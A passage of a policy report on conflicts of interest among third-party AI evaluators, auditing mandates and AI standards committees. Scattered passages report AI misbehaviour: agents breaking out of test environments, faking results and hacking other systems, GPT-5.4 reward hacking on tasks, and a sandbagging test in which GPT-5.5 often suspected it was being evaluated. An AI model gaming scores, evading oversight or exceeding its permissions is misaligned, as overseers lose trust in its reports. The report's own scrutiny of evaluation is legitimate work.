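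Apollo's commercial and policy work overlapped in late September 2026. On 29 September it published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which argues for outside evaluators with employee-like access and discloses that Apollo had taken steps towards becoming one. On 30 September it published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a design Apollo hopes developers and other evaluators will adopt. The same day, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI agents that attack computer systems.

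Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, warned that AI capabilities were outpacing the methods for keeping models under control. As an example, he cited a task in which Claude models sped up the code for training a small model threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. He also told the senators that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are becoming less effective, and proposed four steps before models learn to hide deception. A tester gains little in the short run by admitting that its tools are becoming less effective, although the admission supports a request for better access and more research.

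### METR's conditional advice

Apollo was not the only evaluator at the hearing. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the hearing centred on the Hugging Face incident and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley. The witnesses included Chris Painter, the president of METR, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a small research non-profit called the AI Futures Project. Apollo had named Kokotajlo its first mission director in January, and he had signed the letter demanding mandatory audits two weeks before the hearing. His duty at Apollo is to the mission, so his tie to the company is weaker than a shareholding, but a senator weighing the witnesses' advice would want to know about it.

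Hawley asked instead why AI developers shouldn't simply pay for the damage their systems cause, as other companies do. Evaluators would gain less directly from such a rule than from compulsory testing, because developers could respond by hiring their own safety staff or buying insurance. Evaluators' advice on choosing between liability and testing therefore deserves some extra scrutiny. The two can also work together, and some developers would probably buy audits to help them defend against lawsuits.

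Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, described METR's contribution as factual, saying that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed from AI systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with broad access that includes running the models and analysing training data. METR is one of the few organisations that have done this before.

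METR has less to gain financially than Apollo. It lives mainly on donations, says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. The companies do give it "significant free tokens", which let it use their models for free. Tokens would be a poor bribe because they can't pay salaries. But if a company withdrew them, METR would have to buy them or stop some of its work, and the $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation shows how much buying them could cost.

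A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models. METR advises the office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. If the office later expects developers to follow similar methods, METR will already know them well. The UK's AI Security Institute both funds METR and partners with it. This public money weakens the client conflict by making METR less dependent on developers. It also mildly strengthens the mandate conflict, because some of METR's funders write or inform the rules.

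METR's own policy advice has been more cautious than that of many groups with nothing to sell. In a 2025 comment on the US government's AI Action Plan, METR recommended that officials "prepare and consider" measures such as compulsory reporting of large training runs and outside oversight of safety plans, "as future circumstances may warrant". This left the government to decide whether to impose a mandate. METR has had more influence through voluntary rules. It helped devise the idea that developers should commit in advance to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted such policies.

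METR's critics in Washington have focused on personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluators as too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that he joined only after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judge what models can do. Both points seem fair to me, and they explain why it would be difficult to find evaluators with no ties.

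### AVERI, Fathom and a market for auditors

AVERI, Miles Brundage's non-profit, wants to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal", as Brundage put it at the launch. It plans some pilot audits to show that the work can be done, but it doesn't aim to become the main auditor. Brundage describes the goal as getting "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". If AVERI keeps to this, other organisations will collect most of the audit fees from any law it helps to pass, and AVERI will gain influence and probably grants.

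Auditing could become universal without being compulsory. Brundage hopes that private buyers will create much of the demand. An insurer could charge less for an audited model, a bank could refuse to buy an unaudited one, and an investor could ask for an audit before investing. He also suggests that governments require audits when they buy AI for fields such as health and defence, which would bind only companies that want the contracts. He thinks compulsory government approval before each release would "rarely if ever" be right. He proposes a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. This would make auditors' lives harder, which is a reason to think the proposal is disinterested.

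AVERI has many supporters and says that no donor provides a majority of its funds. It accepts donations from some current non-executive employees of frontier developers, which METR refuses, and five AI companies have offered it free model credits. One listed supporter, Geoff Ralston, also donates to METR, and his investment fund, SAIF, owns part of Apollo. AVERI has won over at least one critic of SB 1047, Dean Ball, who advises it. After the veto, in remarks quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces and named audits of frontier models as one worth discussing.

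Two of AVERI's donors have an interest in its success. One of them, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI agents and testing against a standard that it wrote. More auditing would help the company by giving it information to price its policies and by getting customers used to outside checks. A business in the assurance market is therefore helping to fund a campaign for more assurance, though the gift was legitimate and AVERI disclosed it.

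The other donor, Fathom, is a non-profit that campaigns for what it calls independent verification organisations. These would be private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers against a public standard. Fathom doesn't sell verification, but its influence would grow if governments adopted its model, and it has worked hard to persuade them. In California it sponsored SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025 that would have offered developers voluntary verification and given those that obtained it some protection in lawsuits. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, describes states building such voluntary markets for everyday risks, such as unreliable business software or chatbots that push a teenager towards self-harm, but argues that catastrophic risks are too serious to leave to voluntary measures.

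Fathom seems to agree about the most powerful models. On 23 July 2026 it welcomed the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that OpenAI later endorsed, as the most complete federal framework yet for third-party verification (Fathom, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill that day with five co-sponsors, and that it would require independent audits of frontier developers. The US Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors (Reuters, 2026).

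These auditors would have a bigger job than those in Illinois, who will check only whether a developer has followed its own framework. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, says that under the federal bill verification organisations would assess whether a very large developer's framework, if followed, is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. A company could therefore no longer pass just by following a weak framework. But the work would require rarer skills and more judgement, so it would probably cost more and an auditor's bias would do more damage.

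An earlier draft of the bill would have greatly benefited verifiers. DLA Piper (2026) describes a June version that would have required large developers to retain licensed verification organisations. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, reports that the draft called for audits twice a year and gave verifiers a liability shield. Twice-yearly audits would have given verifiers double the work of yearly ones from the same customers, and the liability shield would have made that work cheaper to provide.

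Fathom prefers licensed competition because the FRONTIER Act wouldn't fix one testing method in law and the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice. The threat of losing a licence gives verifiers some reason to be strict, but it would have to outweigh their incentive to be lenient if developers can choose among them. NetChoice, a technology trade group, attacked the draft for the opposite reason, telling the Washington Examiner for *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that an "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets.

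The events of July gave the campaign its best argument. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had hacked other systems, and the public learned of it only because the companies chose to disclose it, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out. If either had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered the incident, confirmed what happened or forced the company to disclose it. Legislators can check this argument without trusting anyone who sells audits, so they have a reason to want outside scrutiny even if they discount everything evaluators have said in their own favour. The argument doesn't settle whether private auditors, a government inspectorate or a duty to report incidents would be the best remedy.

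Fathom's own essay, *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, acknowledges that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might assess, and that the field has no shared definition of independence. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator "is nearly impossible" at present. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said that people will always doubt the impartiality of a business whose clients pay for its assessments, and that accreditors should therefore check the evaluators.

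The same essay also shows that the industry hopes for a large market. Fathom cites the global testing, inspection and certification business, worth over $400 billion, as proof that such infrastructure can create one. Shea Brown, chief executive of the assurance firm BABL AI, expects legal pressure to start "generating demand pretty soon" and wants companies to be ready. Brown's first priority would be accreditation, because clients can't tell who is competent. Accreditation would benefit both clients and any established firm that obtained it early.

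### Scale AI, Booz Allen and the German inspectors

Scale AI built its business on labelling data for companies that train AI models, and it also has a laboratory that designs and runs tests. In early 2025 it agreed to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers could then have Scale run the tests and share the results with governments if they wished. Scale AI described the arrangement as voluntary throughout.

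Scale's case to government is about who should do the testing. It argued that without efficient third-party testers, governments would have to build their own facilities, which would be very expensive and unable to meet demand. That may be true, although the UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a capable one. Scale was also promoting its own product over a public competitor. A company in this position can do well without a mandate, because a test that carries the government's name is easier to sell.

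Scale has a serious client conflict as well. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, so a developer that sends Scale an unreleased model is sending it to a company nearly half owned by a competitor. Scale has also had better connections in Washington than most evaluators. Its managing director, Michael Kratsios, became the White House's chief science and technology adviser in 2025, though that doesn't show that Scale asked for any particular rule.

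Other contractors have noticed the opportunity. Curi reports that Booz Allen, which works mainly for the US government, evaluates AI systems for clients, and that its head of AI, Eric Syphard, considers many existing evaluations incomplete. He complained that they focus on performance and neglect, for example, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. He is probably right, but Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in selling the missing tests.

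The clearest example of a commercial interest in compulsory testing is in Germany. The TÜV companies already carry out legally required inspections, including of cars and lifts, and their trade association lobbies for them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act let developers of most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assess their own compliance. The association objected and called for independent testing of high-risk AI. TÜV companies also set up a joint venture, the TÜV AI.Lab, to work out how to do such tests.

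The final law kept self-assessment for most of the disputed systems, so the association got much less than it wanted. Its conflict of interest is large but easy to see, because legislators in Berlin know that TÜV companies make money from testing. They are less likely to notice a conflict that arises through a donor, an unpaid adviser or a board seat.

### The organisations compared

The table covers money, evaluation work and public positions up to autumn 2026. As elsewhere in this report, support for voluntary testing doesn't count as support for a mandate.

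| Organisation | Who pays | Does it evaluate? | Does it seek a mandate? | What it has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm | Donors | It helps to build tests | Yes, in SB 1047 and again in the 2026 Senate letter | Its director's decision to give up his Gray Swan stake, after press criticism |
| Gray Swan | Customers and investors | Yes | No; it took no position on SB 1047 | Its founding team's link to the bill, and the divestment |
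| Apollo Research | Developers, other customers, investors and donors | Yes | Not for training-run assessments, which it wants as standard practice | Its investors, its commercial aims and its plan to perform the assessments it recommends |
| METR | Donors, plus a small EU contract; developers supply free tokens | Yes | Only conditionally; it advised the US to prepare possible requirements | Major donors, tokens, the EU contract and its ban on gifts from frontier employees |
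| AVERI | Donors; developers have offered credits | Pilot audits only | In part, through government purchasing rules; otherwise it favours private incentives | Named donors, the offers of credits, and that no donor gives a majority |
| Fathom | Donors | No | Yes for the largest developers, through the FRONTIER Act; its Californian bill was voluntary | Its support for both the federal bill and the verification model |
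| Scale AI | Customers and investors, including Meta | Yes | Not in its agreement with the US institute, which was voluntary | The agreement and its own role as tester |
| TÜV association | Member companies, whose clients pay for inspections | Its members do | Yes, for high-risk AI in the EU | Its membership, which makes the interest obvious |

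## Evaluators as authors of technical standards

Laws that require outsiders to test or audit AI systems rarely specify how. They leave the details to technical standards, some of which evaluators help write. An evaluator on a drafting committee can therefore influence how much and what kind of testing companies must buy, without speaking to a legislator.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

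A technical standard is a document that describes an agreed way to make, test or manage something. A committee drafts it and a standards organisation publishes it. Following it is voluntary until a law or a regulator refers to it, and that reference may be vague. Illinois's frontier law, for example, requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, so a document that most auditors adopted could come to bind the rest, even if no legislator had read it.

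The EU's system is more formal. Since 1985, its product laws have set out only essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which recognised European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that it assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, meaning that they are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

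Suppose a company sells software for screening job applicants, a use the AI Act classes as high-risk. The Act requires any risk that remains after the company has taken precautions to be acceptable, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A harmonised standard might list the tests to run and the records to keep. The company could use its own methods instead, but it would have to convince regulators that they were good enough. Most companies will follow the standard, and some will pay an outside firm to run the tests, even where the Act lets them assess themselves.

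In February 2026 the Commission had not yet published a reference to any standard written for the AI Act, and it was worried about the delay.

### Who writes the European standards

JTC 21, a joint committee that the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for this work. They don't publish its membership, but *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 apparent members, mostly by searching LinkedIn. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

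The European Commission has given two different accounts of who sits on JTC 21. It conceded in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was in the majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. It relied on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025.

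Both counts could be accurate. The Commission put the membership at more than 200, so the Observatory had missed at least 57 people. If there were exactly 200 members, 36 of the missing 57 would have to work outside industry for the questionnaire's count to be right. That is plausible, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason than a civil servant to advertise committee work on LinkedIn. However, "independents" might include freelance consultants, whom the Observatory would have grouped with industry.

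Neither count shows how many members are evaluators, but the Observatory found two people from DEKRA, a German inspection and certification company, and several each from Deloitte and Ernst & Young (EY), which sell both audits and consulting. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so a member from an accounting firm might be speaking for a software company, for the firm's own audit business, or only for herself.

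EY could have ended up assessing standards that its own staff had helped write. The Commission had used the firm to assess earlier draft standards for other laws, and the Observatory asked whether EY would also assess the AI standards while its staff sat on JTC 21. The Commission confirmed that EY would not, and later told the Ombudsman that Commission officials would review the AI standards.

Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because most members do little of the work. An officer on one national committee told the Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. One well-prepared evaluator could have considerable influence in a group that small.

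The Observatory's main complaint, however, is about large technology companies, which its interviewees accused of preferring light standards that are hard to enforce. Evaluators usually have the opposite interest, because they can sell more testing when a standard sets firm requirements than when it only recommends good practice.

### The ISO standards for managing AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by deciding who approves a new system and how staff record risks. A company can hire a certification body to audit it against the standard and issue a certificate. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those certification bodies, including what their auditors must know. Like other qualification rules, these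 requirements favour certification bodies that already employ people who meet them.

Developers' staff have played a large part in writing the ISO standards. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that a Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001. It found a named editor for seven international AI standards, and six of them had an editor from a company.

An anonymous expert active in both JTC 21 and its international counterpart told the Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for the EU to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. The dispute delayed work on that standard by over a year. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because it treats risk mainly as a matter for the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

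If the push had succeeded, an existing certificate would have become a convenient way to show compliance with EU law. Developers that already held one would have had less to change, and certifiers would have gained customers. Developers and certifiers can both profit from the same weak standard, even though their interests often clash.

### Standards that evaluators write themselves

In December 2025 a group of evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum and published its first standard, AEF-1, which covers evaluators' access, their independence and what they disclose. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives AEF-1's subtitle as "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" and lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce as the standard's first author. The other authors include Charles Foster and Michael Chen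 of METR and George Balston of AVERI.

Much of AEF-1 restricts the evaluators who wrote it, which counts in its favour. Its access conditions also help those evaluators negotiate with developers. If a developer offers a tester two days with a model and no technical documents, the tester can point to a minimum that competing testers have also accepted.

Others have started to use AEF-1 although no law requires it. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, follows it and adds practices of its own, such as keeping some test questions private. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to compare evaluation projects, including some with Kenyan participation, but noted that it fitted some cases imperfectly because it was designed for tests of developers' systems. If a regulator later needs an example of accepted practice, it will find AEF-1 easily.

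AVERI is a founding member of the Forum, and AVERI's head, Brundage, calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard". He wants a "gold standard" detailed enough to specify, for example, when a developer should tell auditors how it trained a model and whether they should have those conversations on the developer's premises.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of scrutiny called AI Assurance Levels. Auditors at the lowest level depend heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI generally and the second-lowest for the companies closest to the state of the art.

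Of the paper's 48 authors, nine worked for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, UL Solutions or the AI Underwriting Company, and five more for AVERI. None listed a frontier developer as an employer. The group therefore leaned towards evaluators, much as the editors of the ISO standards leaned towards companies. But the paper lists its authors and their employers on the first page, so readers can count how many worked for each employer, which nobody outside JTC 21 can do for that committee.

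A regulation that adopted one of these levels would also adopt its requirements for access and scope. People who believe in deep audits drafted most of these requirements, including some people who sell such audits. The paper also recommends that the evaluation field set up its own accreditation programme, with tiered certificates for auditors. Evaluators would then decide both what an audit involves and who is qualified to do it. The government would, however, have final approval over the standards of the proposed oversight body for auditors.

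Evaluators and developers also write private standards together. Nemko Digital, the digital arm of a Norwegian testing company, is a founding member of the Appia Foundation, along with Google, Microsoft and the AI insurer Armilla AI. The foundation writes specifications that AI systems can be tested against. Nemko Digital stresses that meeting these specifications is a technical result and "not a legal status", which is true of any private standard until a law refers to it.

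### One company with a standard, tests and insurance

The AI Underwriting Company wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and sells both testing against the standard and insurance for agents. Each of these three activities changes the company's incentives in the other two.

The owner of an agent that answers customers' complaints and can issue refunds might want insurance in case the agent gives away too much money. In this invented example, the test costs $50,000 and the policy pays up to $5 million. If a lenient tester passes a faulty agent and this raises the chance of a full claim by two percentage points, the insurer should expect to lose an extra $100,000, twice the fee for the test. An insurer that does its own testing therefore has a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor paid by the client lacks.

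This works only if the tester bears the loss. If another insurer took on 90% of the risk, leniency would cost the tester just $10,000, less than the $50,000 fee. The policy limit also caps the insurers' loss at $5 million, even if an accident cost strangers $500 million, so insurance gives a tester the least reason to worry about the disasters that frontier audits are mainly meant to prevent.

Because the company wrote the standard, it gains whenever a law or a large buyer refers to it, as it could then sell more tests and insurance policies. It also has a reason to focus the standard on harms that lead to claims. A rule against unauthorised refunds would save an insurer money, but a rule against giving thousands of people slightly biased advice might not, because few of them would notice and sue.

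Two of the company's employees co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues, which urges governments to require, when they buy AI, that frontier developers have explicit insurance for AI-related risks. That would help any company that sells such insurance. It may also be good policy, since insurers would have to put a price on the risks. Given the paper's disclaimer, one can't assume that either employee asked for the requirement.

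### How wording can favour an author

A committee that wanted to stop AI models from helping hackers could require a passing score on a named test that one firm owns, and every developer would have to pay that firm or its licensees. It could instead require testers to hold a credential that only three firms have, or to examine copies of the model saved during training. The last requirement would benefit Apollo Research, which plans to offer such examinations. Each requirement might be justified. The named test might be the best available, and the saved copies might reveal something that tests of the finished model would miss.

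The committee could instead specify a required outcome. For example, the model must not produce working attack code in 100 attempts by skilled testers given forty hours each. Any competent firm could run this test with its own tools, and could adopt a better method without waiting for the committee to revise the standard.

Outcome requirements are hard to write well, though. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the model's true success rate could still be about 3%, which would be dangerous in a model with millions of users. (A common rule of thumb estimates the highest plausible rate by dividing three by the number of attempts.) Someone also has to decide who counts as a skilled tester. For some risks, such as scheming, nobody yet has a good measure of the outcome, so a standard would have to prescribe methods, and the specialists would probably choose them.

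EU rules prevent some self-serving clauses. Under the checklist that the European Commission uses to review harmonised standards, tests should be reproducible, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. A proprietary test could still pass if it was clear and reproducible. The checklist doesn't cover private standards such as AEF-1 unless someone offers them as harmonised standards.

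### Whether the usual checks work

The best reason for letting evaluators write standards is that few other people have spent months trying to make frontier models fail. Keeping evaluators out would also give developers more control over the standards. When the US standards agency, NIST, began drafting a standard for testing AI in 2025, the developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, was among the organisations that sent advice (*FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard*, 2025).

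People who sell tests do not always ask for more of them. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) warned in *Making digital regulation work* that complying with the AI Act's standards would carry significant annual costs and that the standards could keep start-ups out of the market. Robert Kilian runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems, but he also sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would have to pay those costs.

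Standards organisations try to limit self-interest by balancing their membership. EU law gives four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups the right to take part and funding to do so. On average, the consumers' organisation receives €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and the trade unions' organisation receives €366,000. These organisations have some influence, including over a standard that matters a great deal to evaluators. The small-business organisation leads the JTC 21 working group that is drafting the standard on conformity assessment, the process by which a company shows that it complies with the Act.

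But these four organisations have no vote. National standards bodies vote, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about seven people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. The expert was describing technology companies, but a global accounting or inspection firm could do the same.

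Interested parties in any member country can comment on a draft standard without joining a standards body, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). By the time a draft is open for comment, however, the committee has made most of the important choices, and it now has strict time limits for dealing with comments. In October 2025 the standards organisations also agreed to let a draft skip its final vote if an earlier vote had gone well, and asked JTC 21 to have small groups of "already active experts" finish the work (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11*, 2025). These measures save time, but they also give more power to the people who were already writing the standards.

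Publishing the votes would be of limited help, because the record would show how Germany, for example, voted but not who employed the German experts who settled its position. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct discourages participants from revealing who else attended.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy and asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude AI companies and their expertise. The same argument would apply to evaluators. It is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts, but it doesn't justify keeping their identities from the public. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*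 (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations for more openness.

Two legal scholars, Karen Yeung and a co-author named Shaw, would go further and put the Commission in charge of standards for politically contested digital products, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act allows this, but in February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do it. Governments can also write guidance together. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which is partly about the work of third-party evaluators. Officials don't stand to earn fees from such a document,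 but some of the governments run testing institutes whose budgets could grow with demand for evaluations.

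## How these interests could affect findings and advice

Every evaluation involves choices that competent testers could reasonably make in different ways. A conflict of interest can tilt each choice slightly in favor of a client or a campaign, so a report can be biased even if every statement in it is true.

### Choosing a risk and designing a test

An evaluator with three weeks and a small staff can look for only one or two dangers. The client conflict gives the evaluator a reason to choose a danger the developer is happy to have examined, perhaps because its safeguards there are already good. The mandate conflict gives the evaluator a reason to choose a danger that sounds alarming and that only specialists can measure, since legislators who worry about it will want to require specialists. An honest evaluator could make either choice, because developers often know where their systems need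 checking, and specialists should test what they understand best.

Developers also directly influence what evaluators choose to test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. Although suggesting topics is not improper, an evaluator that hopes for an invitation has a reason to take an interest in those four areas, and risks that no developer suggests may go untested.

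Testers also choose how hard to push the model. They run it inside a harness, software that gives it tools, tracks its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens could truthfully have reported that the model was much less capable at hacking.

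If the developer wants its model to look safe, the client conflict gives evaluators a reason to stop testing early. The mandate conflict gives them a reason to use a large budget and the best available harness. But a tester could honestly choose a small budget if worried about misuse by teenagers, or a large one if worried about a hostile government. Developers also don't always want low scores, since a strong result advertises the model. OpenAI asks evaluators to draw out the best performance they can and to report a score that is still rising as a lower bound. It also warns that too large a budget can exaggerate a danger.

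### Interpreting the results

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to the same playbook, human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those passes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The lower number suits a developer with a model to release, while the higher one would have drawn more attention to a campaign. METR also had an ordinary scientific reason to prefer the lower number, because cheating on a ten-hour task doesn't show that a model can do the task.

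The results of Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 were more open to interpretation. Apollo told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. The client conflict favours reporting this as a pass, while the mandate conflict favours concluding that ordinary tests no longer work and evaluators need deeper access. Apollo reported both the good behaviour and the suspicion, as an honest evaluator would.

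Sometimes the dispute is over how to describe a single number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had read a private version of the report, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", though both are accurate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold. A reader looking for bias could find evidence of either conflict of interest in those two conclusions.

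### Publishing and giving advice

Because the developer is its client, an evaluator has an incentive to word its published findings gently, delay them for a long time and redact them generously. An honest evaluator may also accept some delay and redaction, since publishing a working attack before the developer has fixed the flaw would help criminals.

An evaluator that lobbies for mandatory evaluations has an incentive to publish alarming results quickly and leave dull ones unpublished. If it tests for twenty dangers, none of them real, and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the evaluator publishes only the alarms, legislators will probably see evidence of a danger that doesn't exist. But staff who simply lacked the time to write up the dull results would produce the same published record.

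When a legislature asks evaluators for advice, the client conflict pushes them to recommend voluntary tests on terms that developers like, while the mandate conflict pushes them to recommend frequent, deep, compulsory tests, with few organisations qualified to do them. Someone who has spent years finding faults in models may sincerely recommend such compulsory tests. In the summary of its 2026 pilot assessment of four developers, METR wrote that the whole industry should adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of AI. Adopting them would increase demand for METR's work, but the recommendation may also be the obvious lesson of the pilot.

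### How dependence on access affects evaluators

The same pilot offers unusually direct evidence of how a client conflict works without fees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might run without human knowledge or permission. The companies supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. Each could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of that information, so readers might never have learned of it.

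METR writes that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Cutting such claims is reasonable editing, but it would bias the report if equally weak flattering claims stayed in. Outsiders can't check this because they never see the drafts. METR says it stands by its conclusions.

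The four companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could still refuse to take part next time. A reader commenting below the summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true as long as a company can switch evaluators or go without one. An evaluator that loses a large developer loses information it can't get elsewhere.

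Social ties add to the dependence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. A bank can't remove the supervisors who work inside it, although Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to such supervisors.

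### The embedded evaluators of late 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic became the first of the two companies to put such an arrangement into practice. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the publication of their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators are to see that information and publish their reasoning about it. The company says that they shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, which is a hard standard to meet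 for people who work on its premises with its equipment.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four evaluators. The agreements differ a good deal in scope. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Arrangement | Access | Particular terms |
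|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and records | OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
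| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of the inner workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR appears twice in the table, so its two arrangements give the fairest comparison. At Anthropic, its staff can look around much as employees do, while its first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers one training run.

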